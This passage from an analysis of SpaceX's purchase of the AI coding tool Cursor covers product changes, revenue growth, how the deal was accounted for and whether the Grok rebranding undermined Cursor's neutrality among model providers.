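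These figures, if right, apply only to the interface. A developer running several agents would notice less delay when switching between long conversations. The gift-card fix would still take about as long as before, because most of the time goes into running the model and the tests.

The Grok terminal tool changed more. It kept its appearance but began running on Cursor's agent harness. AlternativeTo reported that it also gained models from Anthropic, Google and several developers of open models.

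SpaceXSI announced no changes to prices or plans. From 7 December, teams that call the agent from a workplace application such as Slack must type "@Build" instead of "@Cursor". Existing command-line scripts continue to work.

### Revenue and costs since the purchase

Cursor brought in $608 million between the completion of the purchase and 30 September, Ehsan reported. Counting both days, that is 48 days, so its annualized revenue was

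$608 million × 365 ÷ 48 ≈ $4.6 billion.

Whether growth had slowed depends on the starting point. Compared with the $3 billion that Bloomberg reported in May, revenue had grown by about 13% a month, close to its pace in the spring. Compared with the $4 billion reported in mid-June, it had grown by only about 5% a month. The May comparison is somewhat more reliable because the June figure came from a single unnamed source. Both comparisons, however, mix audited-style accounting with a startup's own measure of annualized revenue, which may include contracts that accountants do not yet count as sales. To reach the $6 billion that Cursor had forecast for the end of 2026, revenue would have to grow by about 7% a month from early September.

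Cursor was a small part of SpaceX's AI revenue, most of whose growth came from elsewhere.

| Revenue | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, from 14 August | None | $0.6 billion |
| Rest of the AI business | $2.6 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Rest of SpaceX | $5.2 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Total | $7.8 billion | $14.6 billion |

Musk told staff in August that AI would bring in more money than rockets by September, according to The Next Web. AI brought in slightly more than the rest of SpaceX combined, and without Cursor the two would have been about equal. Cursor accounted for only 12% of the AI business's growth over the quarter. The AI business grew 830% in a year. Ehsan cautioned that the purchase inflated this figure, which would still have been about 756% without Cursor.

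The fourth quarter will include Cursor for all 92 days. At the same daily rate, Cursor would bring in about $1.2 billion, nearly twice the third-quarter figure.

SpaceX made its first operating profit as a listed company in the third quarter, as Gerut reported, but that does not mean Cursor was profitable. In the second quarter, the AI business had an operating loss of $1.26 billion but adjusted EBITDA of $1.15 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). EBITDA is profit before interest, tax and the gradual loss in value of equipment and other assets, and companies usually adjust it to leave out the cost of paying staff in shares. Adjusted EBITDA therefore makes a business with expensive data centres and, since August, a very large bill for Cursor's staff look more profitable.

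That bill came from the merger itself. Ehsan put the purchase price in SpaceX's accounts at $42.5 billion, with another $23.4 billion in share awards for employees' future work. The $65.9 billion total is more than the agreed $60 billion partly because the contract valued SpaceX's shares at about $129, their average price before completion, while accountants use the price on the day of completion, about $136. At that price, the shares behind the purchase come to about $63 billion. New awards to keep staff may account for much of the remainder.

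Cursor's stockholders alone received 389 million SpaceX shares, worth about $53 billion at that price. Only $42.5 billion counted as purchase price, so SpaceX must have treated at least $10 billion of those shares, about a fifth, as pay for future work. American accounting rules require this when sellers forfeit their shares if they resign. The revest agreements probably triggered this rule, and they gave founders and early employees who were rich on paper a strong reason to stay.

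If SpaceX spreads the $23.4 billion over four years, a common period for such awards, it will record an expense of nearly $6 billion a year. That is more than Cursor's annualized revenue in September, so Cursor will probably reduce SpaceX's reported profit for some time, even if every subscription is profitable. The awards use no cash, but they dilute existing shareholders.

The split also limits how much SpaceX could later have to write off. Goodwill is part of the purchase price, so it must be below $42.5 billion. Cursor's assets exceeded its liabilities by about $2.5 billion in its last accounts before the deal. That leaves roughly $40 billion for goodwill and assets such as software, customer contracts and the Cursor name, which SpaceX has now retired.

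Most of the new shares were in circulation by the autumn. SpaceX's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists 13.58 billion shares on 15 October, about 400 million more than in late July. The purchase accounts for nearly all of the increase. Ehsan reported that the shares closed at $137.92 on the day of the renaming, about 2% above the price in the June offering. At that closing price, the shares and awards that SpaceX exchanged for Cursor were worth about $64 billion, still above the agreed price.

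### Did SpaceX damage what it bought?

Ehsan argued that developers had liked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral, and that the Grok name could make them fear being locked in. OpenAI's notice supports this argument. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, but it decided to leave within two weeks of the purchase and named the new owner as the reason. OpenAI might have charged an independent Cursor high prices, but it would not have had this objection.

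By December, customers had a wider choice of models than on the day of the purchase. Truell said the company was "continuing to double down" on model choice, and so far it has done so. But the choice is less secure than it was, because it now depends on companies that compete with SpaceX, and one of them, OpenAI, recently tried to leave.

SpaceX can also favour its own models without removing anyone else's. When it released Grok 4.6 in August, it doubled the usage included in Cursor subscriptions for a week, tbreak reported. It charged $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, so the gift-card job costs $0.66, compared with $1.80 on GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who chooses Grok for its lower price has lost nothing. But SpaceX sets that price and can sell below cost to win users, so a low price does not prove that the model is cheap to run.

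Cheaper models could make up for a large loss of customers, at least in Cursor's accounts. If Cursor keeps $5 of every $100 in sales after paying for models and computing, and in-house models raise that to $25, it could lose 80% of its sales and still earn the same gross profit. Losing a customer today costs SpaceX very little when margins are that thin.

That calculation does not justify a $60 billion price, which made sense only if Cursor's sales grew several times over while its margin improved. SpaceX also needs the session records that customers generate, and it would learn little about why other programmers prefer Claude from a shrinking group of Grok enthusiasts. Cheaper models therefore have to attract more customers than the loss of neutrality drives away.

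Cursor also faces competition from free software. The Next Web reported that some businesses were moving to open-source harnesses that send each task to a cheap model, and that some claimed to have cut costs by 97%. It treated this as an argument for owning GPUs and as an argument against paying $60 billion for a product that sits on top of the models. It concluded that only one of these arguments could be right, but both can be, because if good harnesses become free, SpaceX can still earn money by running cheap models for anyone who wants them, even though it will have paid too much for Cursor's editor.

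The sales figures are the best evidence so far on whether customers stayed, since they cover every paying customer, and they show no mass departure by 30 September. But they are weak evidence about neutrality, because OpenAI's models were still available throughout that period, the product was still called Cursor, and business customers on annual contracts had little chance to leave in seven weeks. The stronger case at this stage is that SpaceX has made Cursor's neutrality more fragile without yet destroying it, and that it is too early to tell whether its cheaper models can compensate.
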